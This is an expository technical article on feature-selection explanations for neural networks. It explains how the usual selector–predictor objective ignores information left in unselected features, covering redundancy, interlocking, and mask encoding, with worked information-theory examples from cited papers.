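# Information left in unselected features when explanations are trained only on the selected part

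## Explanations that select features, and the objective they are trained on

Feature selection explains a prediction by naming a few parts of the input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and leaving out the rest. Many other methods for explaining neural networks give every feature a numerical score. A selection is cruder, since each feature is either in or out, but it is quick to read, and a computer can test whether the selected features are enough to produce the same prediction.

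Most methods of this kind use that test as their training signal. The test scores only the features the explanation keeps and does not measure how much the left-out features still reveal about the answer. This gap causes the problems that researchers have since found in such explanations.

### A beer review

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) uses reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where users describe a beer in prose and rate its appearance, smell, palate and taste from 0 to 5 stars. One reviewer gave a beer five stars for appearance. Lei and colleagues want the explanation for this rating to be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Those words, with their positions in the text, are the selected part, which work on text usually calls the rationale. Everything else in the review is the remainder, which many papers call the complement. Here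 the remainder says that the beer was delicious and had a brilliant finish, so a person who saw only the remainder might well guess a high rating too.

### Selector and predictor

Two neural networks produce the explanation and the prediction together. The selector chooses the features, and the predictor makes its prediction from those features. Lei and colleagues call these networks the generator and the encoder. A training step for one input runs as follows.

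1. The input arrives as a list of *d* features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. For a review of 145 words, about the average in the beer data, *d* is 145.
2. The selector takes in the whole input and outputs a probability distribution over possible selections. A random draw from it gives the mask $m$, a list of *d* zeros and ones that records which features stay.
3. The mask blanks out the features marked zero. The result is the masked input, $x \odot m$. A blank can be the number zero, a padding symbol, or a special mark that no real feature value can take.
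4. The predictor receives the masked input and outputs a prediction.
5. A loss function measures how far the prediction lies from the answer $y$, and training changes the weights of both networks so as to lower the loss.

The selector and predictor are trained jointly on a shared loss. The selector is given no labels for the correct words, so it learns only from how well the predictor performs on the selected words.

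The selector network replaces a direct search, which would be infeasible because a review of 145 words has more than $10^{43}$ possible selections. A trained selector needs only one pass through a network per review. However, step 2 makes the selector harder to train. Gradient training depends on how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and a mask of hard zeros and ones does not change by small amounts. Lei and colleagues get around this by drawing several masks and shifting the selector's probabilities towards those with a low loss. A common alternative replaces the hard draw with a smooth approximation during training.

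Joint training can also get stuck on a worse selection. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes an input of two sentences, the first more informative than the second. If the selector starts by picking the second sentence, the predictor learns to work with that one and does badly on the first, which it has never received. Switching would then raise the loss, so the selector keeps picking the second sentence and the more informative one stays in the remainder. In the paper's numerical illustration, the loss is 1 when the selector and predictor both use the first sentence and 2 when both use the second, but it rises from 2 to 10 if only the selector switches.

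### The objective

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, write down the objective that most of these methods share. With $s$ for the selector, $f$ for the predictor and $N$ training examples, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(s, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{m_i \sim s(x_i)} \big[\, \ell\big(f(x_i \odot m_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert m_i \rVert \,\big].$$

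$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the masks that the selector might draw. The first term inside the brackets is the prediction loss on the masked input. The second is the number of kept features, $\lVert m_i \rVert$, times a positive constant $\lambda$, the penalty per feature.

Neither term measures the information left in the unselected features. If the masks and the predictor are held fixed and every unselected value in the data set is overwritten, the predictor receives the same masked inputs, the masks stay the same size, and the objective does not change. The unselected values affect the objective only through the selector, which uses them to help choose the mask. So a selector that leaves nothing useful behind gets the same score as one that leaves enough to predict the answer perfectly, provided that their selected parts are equally small and equally predictive. If anything, the penalty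 $\lambda$ pushes information out of the selection, because dropping a feature lowers the objective when keeping it would reduce the loss by less than $\lambda$.

An objective that also accounts for the unselected features is easy to write. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods in a common notation, where $u(S)$ is the value of a feature set $S$, for instance how well a model predicts from $S$ alone. Most of the selection methods among them maximise $u(S)$ with a limit or penalty on the size of $S$. One method for images, the Masking Model, also subtracts a multiple of $u$ for the features outside $S$. Later sections discuss such objectives and other remedies.

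### Three founding methods

Lei and colleagues use squared error as the prediction loss. Besides the penalty on length, they add one for each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favors phrases over scattered words. They tested the selector on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked what each sentence was about. For appearance, it kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences about appearance. The figures were 7% and 95.1% for smell, and 7% and 80.2% for palate. A model that picked about as many words by attention weights (numbers a network uses to weight its inputs) scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. These are good results for a system trained without annotations, but they measure agreement with human readers about topic, not what the unselected words reveal. The ratings for different aspects of a beer also correlate at 63.5% on average. Lei and colleagues feared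 this would confuse the model, so they trained on reviews where the correlation was weaker. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, a 2019 follow-up, replicated the beer setting and reported a lower prediction error from the selected words, with the stated aim of matching systems that use the full text.

Chen, Song and colleagues introduced L2X, short for "learning to explain", in *Learning to Explain* (2018). The user fixes a number *k*, and the selector keeps *k* features of every input (during training the approximate sampling can keep fewer), with no penalty on the number selected. Left-out features are set to zero. Chen and colleagues applied L2X to a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and let it keep ten words per review, where the average review has 231. When they gave the original network the review with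 all other words blanked, its prediction matched the one it made on the full review in over 90% of cases. Human judges who saw only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of reviews, compared with 83.3% for people who had the whole text.

One input may need two features and another nine, so *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the size of the selection vary between inputs instead of fixing *k*. The penalty $\lambda$ controls how large the selection gets. INVASE also adds a third network, the baseline, which predicts the answer from the full input but does not score the remainder. As Covert and colleagues explain, the baseline mainly steadies the training of the selector, whose learning signal is otherwise noisy.

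### Entropy and mutual information

Both L2X and INVASE have a justification in information theory, and the same few quantities give a precise way to talk about the remainder.

The entropy of an answer $Y$ is the average uncertainty about it before anyone has looked at the input:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If half of all reviews are positive and half negative, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If 90% are positive it is about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "positive" is usually right. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that is left once $A$ is known, and the mutual information is the difference:

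$$I(Y; A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

It is zero when $A$ says nothing about $Y$, and equals $H(Y)$ when $A$ settles the matter. Conditional mutual information is the further drop in uncertainty from learning $R$ when $A$ is already known:

$$I(Y; R \mid A) = H(Y \mid A) - H(Y \mid A, R).$$

$I(Y; R \mid A)$ can be smaller or larger than $I(Y; R)$. Suppose $A$ and $R$ are two sentences that each state the rating outright. Then $R$ alone determines the rating, so $I(Y; R) = H(Y)$, but it adds nothing to $A$, so $I(Y; R \mid A) = 0$. Now suppose $A$ and $R$ are two fair coin tosses and $Y$ records whether they match. Neither toss alone gives any information about $Y$, so $I(Y; R) = 0$, but $R$ determines $Y$ once $A$ is known, so $I(Y; R \mid A) = 1$ bit.

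Let $A$ stand for the selected part and $R$ for the remainder, each with its blanks in place. Together they make up the whole input $X$, and the information in $X$ splits into two pieces:

$$I(Y; X) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; R \mid A).$$

A common choice for the prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the correct answer. The lowest average value that any predictor can reach on this loss is $H(Y \mid A)$. Lowering the loss therefore amounts to raising $I(Y; A)$, as far as the predictor is flexible enough, and Chen and colleagues derive L2X from just this goal. (The blanks show which positions the selector kept, so $I(Y; A)$ also counts whatever the mask itself gives away, which allows the mask to act as a code for the answer.)

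The data fix the left-hand side of the equation, so when training raises $I(Y; A)$, it must lower $I(Y; R \mid A)$, the information the remainder adds to $A$, by the same amount. But $I(Y; R)$, the information the remainder gives about $Y$ on its own, does not appear in the equation, and training on the shared objective lets it take almost any value.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and remainder accuracy

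Researchers usually call a selection sufficient if it predicts the answer as well as the whole input does, and comprehensive if the remainder predicts the answer clearly worse than the selection does. The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists both among the properties of a good rationale, but uses a stricter definition of comprehensiveness, in which the text outside the rationale should not contain enough information to predict the correct label. In the notation above, sufficiency means that $I(Y; R \mid A)$ is close to zero, and comprehensiveness means that $I(Y; R)$ is well below $I(Y; A)$.

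Remainder accuracy is the accuracy of a predictor trained and tested on the remainder alone. A predictor trained only on selected parts may fail on remainders because they are unfamiliar, so its failure would be weak evidence that they lack information. Remainder accuracy should also be compared with a baseline, because a predictor that always answers "positive" is right 90% of the time if 90% of reviews are positive.

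Suppose, using invented figures, that positive and negative reviews are equally common and that a predictor reaches 92% accuracy on full reviews, 91% on the selected words and 89% on the remaining words. The selection is sufficient to within one percentage point, but it is hardly comprehensive, because the remaining words predict the label almost as well. The training loss would not reflect this, since it is computed only on the selected words.

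### Explaining the data and explaining a network

The answer $y$ in the objective can come from two places, and the explanation means something different in each case.

The target $y$ can be the true label in a data set, such as the star rating of a beer review. The selection then points to features that predict the rating. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, call this setting "in-situ". In the "post-hoc" setting, which includes L2X, $y$ is the output of an existing network on the full input, and the selection points to features that predict that output, right or wrong. The two settings are easy to confuse because they share a formula, and researchers sometimes classify the same method differently. Senetaire and colleagues list INVASE as post-hoc. Covert and colleagues observe that its predictor learns from the true labels, not another network's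 outputs, so they take that predictor to be the model being explained. By their description of the training procedure, INVASE explains labels, which would make it in-situ.

Each setting has its own standard of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the data if it selects the features that carry information about the answer. It is faithful to the model if it selects the features whose values affect the explained network's output.

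Even when the selector and predictor together make the predictions, the selected features are not automatically a faithful explanation, because the selector takes in the entire input before it chooses. Unselected input can therefore affect the prediction through the choice of mask. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* credits selection methods with a "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. This guarantee holds only for the predictor taken alone, given the mask.

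An explanation of an existing network can meet one of the two standards and fail the other entirely. Suppose again that a review's two sentences each state the rating, and that the network uses only the first. L2X trains its own predictor to imitate the network from partial inputs. That predictor can reproduce the network's output equally well from either sentence, so the objective scores the two sentences equally. An explanation that selects the second sentence is sufficient, and that sentence does carry information about the rating, but the network never used it.

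## Why the features left out can still predict the answer

Features outside an explanation can predict the answer for three reasons. They may repeat information in the selected features. They may contain additional information that a penalty or limit on the selection's size kept out. Or training may have settled early on a poor selection and left out better features.

A selector that keeps the same features for every input is the simplest case to analyse. Its mask never changes, so the mask cannot encode the answer.

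### The chain rule for a fixed selection

Let $S$ be the set of kept features, $X_S$ the selected part and $X_{\text{rest}}$ the remainder. The split of $I(Y;X)$ given in the previous section follows from subtracting and adding $H(Y \mid X_S)$:

$$I(Y;X) = \big[H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S)\big] + \big[H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big] = I(Y;X_S) + I(Y;X_{\text{rest}} \mid X_S).$$

The last term, which is what the remainder adds to the selected part, also turns up inside the training loss. If the predictor assigns probability $q(y \mid x_S)$ to each answer, its average logarithmic loss is

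$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid X_S)}{q(Y \mid X_S)}\right] + I(Y;X_{\text{rest}} \mid X_S) + H(Y \mid X).$$

*Scalable and Accurate Online Feature Selection for Big Data* (2015) gives this three-way split and credits it to Brown, Pocock and colleagues in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* (2012). The first term is the gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, which training reduces. The second depends only on which features are in $S$ and falls with a better selection. The third is uncertainty that no feature can resolve.

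Applying the chain rule in the opposite order gives the information in the remainder alone:

$$I(Y;X_{\text{rest}}) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;X_S \mid X_{\text{rest}}).$$

So the remainder is uninformative only if the selected part holds information that the remainder cannot replace. The training loss does not reward that.

### Two noisy copies of one bit

Let $Y$ be a fair coin toss. Feature $X_1$ reports the result wrongly 10% of the time, and feature $X_2$ reports it wrongly 20% of the time, with independent errors. Write $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the entropy of an event with probability $p$. Then

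$$I(Y;X_1) = 1 - h(0.1) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits},$$
$$I(Y;X_2) = 1 - h(0.2) = 1 - 0.722 = 0.278 \text{ bits}.$$

With both features there are four cases. Both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, both are wrong with probability 0.02, only $X_1$ is right with probability 0.18, and only $X_2$ is right with probability 0.08. The features therefore agree 74% of the time, and when they do, they are right with probability 0.72/0.74 = 0.973. In the other 26% of cases $X_1$ is right with probability 0.18/0.26 = 0.692. The uncertainty left is

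$$H(Y \mid X_1, X_2) = 0.74\,h(0.027) + 0.26\,h(0.308) = 0.74 \times 0.179 + 0.26 \times 0.890 = 0.364 \text{ bits},$$

so $X_2$ adds only 0.469 − 0.364 = 0.105 bits to $X_1$.

$X_2$ does not improve accuracy. When the features disagree, the better guess is still the one $X_1$ gives, so accuracy is 0.72 + 0.18 = 90% with or without $X_2$. But $X_2$ changes the confidence of the guess from 90% every time to 97% when the features agree and 69% when they disagree. The logarithmic loss rewards this change in confidence, which accuracy does not measure.

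The table adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per kept feature to the loss, for two values of $\lambda$.

| Kept features | Accuracy | Loss in bits | Loss plus penalty, λ = 0.05 | Loss plus penalty, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $X_2$ | 80% | 0.722 | 0.772 | 0.922 |
| $X_1$ | 90% | 0.469 | 0.519 | 0.669 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 90% | 0.364 | 0.464 | 0.764 |

The best selection keeps both features at the lower penalty and only $X_1$ at the higher one. It drops the other feature when $\lambda$ rises above 0.105, and drops $X_1$ too above 0.531. (With natural logarithms, which most software uses, the thresholds are 0.073 and 0.368.) Between these thresholds, the best selection leaves out a feature that predicts the answer with 80% accuracy.

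### Redundancy

Of the 0.278 bits in $X_2$, 0.105 are new and the other 0.173 repeat what $X_1$ already gives. Vergara and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information*, give a general formula for this gap. For two features it reads

$$I(Y;X_2 \mid X_1) - I(Y;X_2) = I(X_1;X_2 \mid Y) - I(X_1;X_2).$$

The first term on the right is complementarity, how much the features interact once the answer is known, and the second is redundancy, the information they share. Here the errors are independent, so the complementarity is zero. The features agree 74% of the time, so the redundancy is $1 - h(0.26) = 0.173$ bits, which matches.

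Exact copies, such as two sentences that each state the rating, are the extreme case. Once the selector keeps one, any positive penalty is enough to make it leave out the other, even though the omitted sentence alone would predict the rating perfectly.

A left-out feature can also help predict the answer by repeating only part of a complete selection. In another example from Vergara and Estévez, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent fair coin tosses and $X_4$ is a copy of $X_1$. The answer is 1 if $X_1$ is 1 or if $X_2$ and $X_3$ differ. The first three features determine the answer, yet $X_4$ alone still lowers the uncertainty about it from 0.811 bits to 0.5. By contrast, $X_2$ alone carries no information about the answer, but adding it to $X_1$ and $X_3$ removes 0.5 bits of uncertainty that would remain even if the predictor also had $X_4$.

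The unselected features can even be more informative than the selected ones. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, model a beer review as three binary features. The sentence about smell influences the smell rating, the rating influences the sentence about overall impression, and the sentence about palate merely tends to follow the other two. They set the probabilities so that each feature alone predicts the rating with 90% accuracy, and conclude that the usual criterion gives no reason to prefer the sentence about smell. By the same arithmetic as before, each feature carries 0.531 bits of information about the rating. The sentences on smell and overall impression together carry 0.742 bits, and the palate sentence adds nothing to them. A selector limited to one sentence may therefore keep the one about palate, reach the best loss possible under that limit, and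 leave out the two sentences that together contain all the review's information about the rating.

Film reviews have a lot of this repetition. In the *MovieReview* data set, annotators marked the phrases that support each verdict, on average 145 of 775 words in nine separate spans. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls these marks "over-complete" because they contain several phrases that are each highly predictive. In its experiments, the method of Lei and colleagues kept only 21.1% of the marked words. The method had room for the rest, since it was penalized only for keeping more than 20% of a review and the annotators had marked about 19%. Redundancy would explain part of the omission, because a predictor that already has two clear verdicts gains little from a third. But only 35.6% of the words the method kept were marked, so it also made plain mistakes.

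### Sufficiency as conditional independence

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, prove an exact version of the statement that a sufficient selection leaves nothing to add. Let $V(S)$ be the best score, meaning the lowest average loss with its sign reversed, that any predictor can reach from the features in $S$. They assume that the best possible predictor is among those available, and that the loss is strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities minimise it on average. Then $S$ scores as well as the full input exactly when

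$$Y \perp X_{\text{rest}} \mid X_S,$$

that is, when the answer is independent of the remainder given the selected part.

Under a strictly proper loss, the best predictor from $X_S$ outputs the true distribution $P(Y \mid X_S)$, and its score is a constant minus the uncertainty left in $Y$. If the remaining features $X_{\text{rest}}$ are independent of $Y$ given $X_S$, adding them does not change that distribution, so the uncertainty and the score stay the same. Conversely, the score improves whenever the added features change the distribution, so equal scores mean that they never change it. For the logarithmic loss, the condition is equivalent to $I(Y;X_{\text{rest}} \mid X_S) = 0$.

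Accuracy does not meet the requirement on the loss because it is not strictly proper. In the example of the noisy copies, $X_1$ is sufficient by accuracy, although $X_2$ still adds 0.105 bits. Zheng and Raskutti mention squared error as an example in their proof, but Lei and colleagues apply it to a single predicted number for beer ratings, and in that form it rewards only predicting the right average. It would not detect unselected features that help predict whether a rating will be typical or extreme without changing the average.

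Conditional independence does not determine how well the unselected features predict the answer on their own. Zheng and Raskutti give an example in which $X_1$ is a random number with variance 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and $Y$ is $X_3$ plus noise, with each noise term also having variance 1. With no features, the squared error in predicting $Y$ is 4. Knowing $X_3$ reduces it to 1, and the other two features cannot reduce it further, so $X_3$ is sufficient. But $X_2$ alone reduces the error from 4 to 2. $X_3$ carries 1 bit of information about $Y$, and the other two features together carry 0.5 bits.

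MinShap is a method for finding features like $X_3$. It starts from Shapley values, a common way to score features. A feature's Shapley value is how much it improves the predictor's score when features are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, the averages are 2/6 for $X_1$, 5/6 for $X_2$ and 11/6 for $X_3$, so the two redundant features still get positive values. MinShap uses the minimum instead of the average. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each add nothing when $X_3$ comes before them, so their minimum is 0, while $X_3$ always adds at least 1. MinShap therefore keeps $X_3$ and drops $X_1$ and $X_2$, as intended, although both still predict $Y$.

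This works only if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti derive this condition by assuming that the data contain no accidental independences and that the answer does not influence any feature. Both assumptions can fail. In the earlier example of two coin tosses that either match or differ, each toss adds nothing when it comes first, so MinShap drops both. In the model of Chang and colleagues, the rating influences one of the features.

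Exact copies cause a separate problem. Zheng and Raskutti define the features to keep as those that still add something when all the others are present. If two features are copies, neither adds anything when the other is present, so this rule discards both. Vergara and Estévez had already pointed out this drawback of the same rule. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that there is only one smallest sufficient set. That is a strong assumption for text, because reviewers often state a verdict twice.

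### A penalty or limit that is too tight

Redundancy leaves information in the remainder even when the selected part is sufficient. A tight penalty or limit on size also leaves information there, by making the selected part insufficient. For example, let $Y$ take four values with equal probability, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two binary digits that number them. Each digit carries 1 bit about $Y$, and the digits are independent. If the selector may keep only one digit, the other is just as informative about $Y$, and the selected digit contains none of that information. Allowing a second feature solves the problem here, whereas a second feature would not help the predictor if the two were exact copies.

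The selector weighs the penalty only against the information a feature adds to the other selected features, so the same $\lambda$ can drop a feature that alone predicts the answer with 80% accuracy and keep one that is useless alone but predictive when combined with another. Selecting a fixed number of features, as L2X does, also leaves out more information on some inputs than on others.

A strict statistical test, like a penalty, can leave out informative features. Zheng and Raskutti applied MinShap to house prices in California, with eight features per district and a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees). MinShap kept latitude, longitude and median income, and the squared error on new data was 0.346. Another test kept seven features, and the error was 0.316. The features that only the second test kept evidently held some information that the three did not. Zheng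 and Raskutti acknowledge that taking the minimum is conservative, and in their simulations MinShap missed more of the relevant features when samples were small.

### Interlocking

Training can also fail to reach the best selection that the objective allows. In the trap described in the previous section, the selector and predictor both settle on the less informative of two sentences. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* calls this interlocking and attributes it to the shape of the loss. In its numerical example, a predictor fitted to the first, more informative sentence has a loss of 1 on that sentence and 20 on the second. A predictor fitted to the second sentence has a loss of 10 on the first and 2 on the second.

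1. Hold the predictor fixed, and let the selector choose the first sentence with probability $p$. The average loss is a straight line in $p$. It is $p + 20(1-p) = 20 - 19p$ for the predictor fitted to the first sentence, and $10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p$ for the other.
2. Now let the predictor adapt fully to each value of $p$. The loss becomes the lower of the two lines, $\min(20 - 19p,\ 2 + 8p)$.
3. This curve starts at 2 when $p = 0$, climbs to about 7.3 at $p = 2/3$, and falls to 1 at $p = 1$. A selector that starts below two-thirds lowers its loss by moving towards the second sentence, and ends up at 2 instead of 1.

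The general theorem covers a selector that picks one sentence from any number of them. For a fixed predictor, the loss is linear in the selection probabilities, so the loss of the best predictor is concave in them. This means a mixture of two selection policies never has a lower loss than the weighted average of their separate losses, because one predictor shared by both policies can do no better than a separate predictor for each. A concave function can have a local minimum at each corner, where the selector always picks the same sentence, and gradient training can stop at any of these minima.

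Concavity allows such traps but does not guarantee them, since a straight line is also concave. If one predictor could reach a loss of 1 on the first sentence and 2 on the second, the curve would be $2 - p$, which falls steadily toward the better sentence. A selector would then stay on the second sentence only because the predictor had not yet learned to use the first. The severity of interlocking therefore depends on how well one predictor can handle different selections and how much it is trained on each, which has to be determined by experiment.

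*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* deliberately created the trap in an experiment on beer reviews. The first sentence of a review usually describes appearance. It contained the passage that annotators had marked for aroma in only 0.5% of test reviews, and the one for palate in only 0.2%. Before joint training began, the predictor trained on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. The method of Lei and colleagues then selected the first sentence in 14.5%, 31.2% and 80.5% of reviews for aroma, and in 63.9%, 83.1% and 100% for palate. After 20 passes, accuracy on palate was still 75.6%, compared with 83.8% in ordinary training, even though the selected sentence almost never contained the marked passage.

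In a second experiment, the trap came from the data. A punctuation mark added to the first sentence predicted the label, but less reliably than the proper sentences can. When the mark's reliability was 0.7, the selector for aroma chose the first sentence in 12.6% of reviews. At 0.8, it chose that sentence in 99.9%.

Evidence from ordinary training is weaker. During the first seven passes through the training data, selectors for aroma and palate picked the sentence giving the overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews, which fits the theory. The proposed remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities, and trains the selector through it. On palate, A2R raised agreement with the annotators from 51.0 to 58.0 on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected words that annotators marked) and recall (the share of marked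 words that were selected). Accuracy rose only from 83.8% to 84.0%. Interlocking could produce this pattern, but so could redundancy, because the objective differs little between two sentences that predict almost equally well.

A2R also failed in the hardest artificial case, palate after 20 passes, where it still chose the first sentence in 97.0% of reviews. When the selector was trained only through the second predictor, which in theory avoids interlocking, it chose the first sentence in 97.3%. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* suggests that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to keep learning. If so, part of the damage in these experiments came from the long pre-training itself.

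*Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) argues that earlier remedies only mitigate the problem. It attributes much of the problem to the hard mask, because the predictor's weights change a little at every step while the selector's choices stay the same until some probability crosses a threshold. It therefore separates the two optimisations and searches for the selector with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates and needs no gradients. But even a search that never got stuck would only return the best selection under the objective, which for the two noisy copies with a penalty of 0.2 is $X_1$ alone, with $X_2$ left in the remainder.

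## How the choice of features can reveal what was left out

When a selector keeps different features for different inputs, its choice of features can carry information about the answer beyond what the values of those features provide. This is called mask encoding. The predictor can learn from this information, so a selection can predict the answer perfectly even when the selected values are useless as evidence.

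### The first word and the last word

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example. Each beer review is either positive or negative, and the full text always determines which. The selector keeps only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor is always right because it checks which end of the review the word came from. The kept words might be "The" and "today", while every phrase about the beer is still in the unselected text.

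The selection is sufficient, and it is as short as a selection can be without being empty. Let $M$ be the mask and $V$ the kept values, which together make up the selected part $A$. Then

$$I(Y;A) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;V \mid M).$$

Training increases the total information that the mask and the selected words give about the label, regardless of how much comes from each. In this example, if half the reviews are positive, the mask provides the full 1 bit and the words add nothing.

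The paper calls this degeneration and warns that it can happen whenever the selector can work out the label itself. The selector could also encode the label in punctuation, keeping a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. One of the paper's proposals makes such codes easier for the selector to find. To improve accuracy, it gives the selector the label that a separate classifier predicts from the full text. This adds no new information, since the classifier works from the same text, but the selector now only has to pass the label on, not work it out. The paper therefore adds a second predictor that penalizes the selector for evidence left in the unselected text.

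Its example from real data is less clear than the toy case. From a negative review of a cloudy beer with "no head, no lacing", the selector with the extra input, trained without the second predictor, kept only ". looks", "no" and "no". That is a poor explanation, but "no" comes from a real complaint, so we can't tell from this example whether the predictor relied on the words or on a code.

### Encoding the class with one feature

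*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) proves that the joint training objective rewards selectors that encode the class in their choice of features. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the class, that there are no more classes than features, that no real feature value looks like a blank, and that the penalty grows with every kept feature. Under these conditions, the selector that best satisfies the objective keeps at most one feature of any input.

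The proof works by counting masks. With $d$ features, there are $d$ masks that keep exactly one feature, so each class can have its own mask. The next step is to modify an arbitrary selector that keeps two or more features of some inputs.

1. Where it kept nothing, leave it alone.
2. Where it kept anything, let it work out the class from the full input and keep only the feature assigned to that class.
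3. Let the predictor look up the class from the position of that feature and ignore its value.

The prediction loss on the changed inputs falls to zero, its minimum, and the penalty falls wherever the old selector kept more than one feature, so the old selector was not the best one.

The empty mask can also stand for a class. Keeping one word for positive reviews and none for negative ones works as well as the code that uses first and last words, and it halves the average penalty.

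If the input doesn't fully determine the class, the selector has to convey a list of class probabilities instead. Jethani and colleagues show that masks keeping at most $J$ features are enough, where $J$ is the smallest number for which there are at least as many such masks as distinct lists. A 784-pixel image has 785 masks that keep at most one pixel and 307,721 that keep at most two. This extension proves that such a code exists, but not that training favors it.

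They also found the effect in practice, on images of handwritten digits. L2X kept a single pixel per image and still reached an accuracy of 96.0%, against 97.8% for a network with access to every pixel. The value of the pixel cannot explain this. A black or white pixel in a fixed place supports only two different guesses, and with ten digits that means about 20% accuracy. When Jethani and colleagues passed the same selections to a predictor trained on random sets of pixels, which had no chance to learn L2X's code, accuracy fell to 11.4%. (That predictor had seen about half the pixels of each training image and practically never just one, so unfamiliar input may account for part of the fall.)

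INVASE's score fell from 93.1% to 50.3% in the same test, but it had kept much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization. A third system, which they trained jointly as a baseline, kept few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, as one would expect if it had found the code words that use the fewest pixels.

### Features that decide which other features matter

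The choice of features may encode only part of the answer. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting which patients with chest pain will die. Cardiac imaging is informative if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may be informative if troponin is normal. A selector can use troponin to choose which image to keep, then leave troponin out of the explanation. The predictor can still infer the troponin result from the kind of image it receives. Jethani and colleagues call features like troponin control flow features.

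Their second result covers answers generated by a decision tree. Each branch ends in a leaf, where a formula produces the answer from a set of features, and no two leaves use the same set. The proof compares a selector that keeps every feature along the branch with one that keeps only those in the leaf. Both allow the best possible prediction, because the set of kept features identifies the leaf. The second selector keeps fewer features, so any positive penalty favors it. Keeping the whole branch is therefore not optimal, but the proof doesn't identify the best selector because it compares only these two.

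The argument fails if two leaves use the same features in different ways, since the set of selected features then no longer identifies the leaf. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) remove this restriction and also cover numerical answers and any number of classes. They study switch features, which affect the answer only through the range their value falls in. In their example, temperature is the switch feature, and a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when it is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is higher.

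Ellinson and colleagues compare two objectives. In the intended one, the predictor may use only the values of the selected features. In the one that joint training actually minimizes, it also receives the blanks. They assume a penalty small enough that the best selector under the intended objective keeps every important feature, including the switch. They prove that this selector is not the best one under the actual objective by changing the selector to blank out the temperature on warm days and the predictor to treat a blank temperature as a sign of a warm day. The predictions stay the same, but the penalty is smaller because the selector keeps one fewer feature on warm days.

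The blank can stand for either range, so the selector can use it for the more common one and omit the switch at least as often as that range occurs. If nine days in ten were warm, nine explanations in ten could leave out the temperature without losing accuracy. Ellinson and colleagues call this a lower bound on the achievable rate of misidentification. A given training run may fall below this rate because it may never produce this code, and a better code may omit the switch even more often.

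They tested the bound on synthetic data with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh determines which of two formulas produces the answer. Both signs are equally likely, so the bound is 50%. Across three data sets with 20 runs each, INVASE missed the switch in about 49% of inputs and L2X in about 42%. (Their own method, Hide&Seek, which fills in left-out features with random values, had a median of zero.)

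Both rates are close to 50%, but L2X's rate means little because L2X had to keep five of the eleven features, and a random choice of five would miss the switch in 55% of inputs. On one of the three data sets, L2X did no better than chance overall, finding 44% of the relevant features compared with 45% for a random choice.

INVASE provides much better evidence. In two of the data sets, each input has either three or five relevant features, including the switch, depending on the switch's sign. If INVASE selected every other relevant feature, its detection rate would be 90% if it omitted the switch only from inputs with five, 83% if only from inputs with three, and 87% if from a random half of all inputs. INVASE scored 90% on one data set and 83% on the other, which matches what would happen if it omitted the switch for only one sign, so that the omission indicated the sign. When Ellinson and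 colleagues added the missing switch back by hand, the rate rose to at least 99.8%.

INVASE could have omitted the switch in more than half of the inputs. The two formulas use different features, so by the argument of Jethani and colleagues, a selector could omit it every time. In their experiments on similar data, INVASE selected the switch in 38% to 47% of inputs and L2X in 24% to 62%. They attribute these selections to incomplete optimization in INVASE and to a fixed quota in L2X that can leave room for the switch. Ellinson and colleagues also ran each method once on data with correlated features. INVASE omitted the switch in 94% of inputs at a correlation of 0.1, far above the bound, but in only 16% at a correlation of 0.9.

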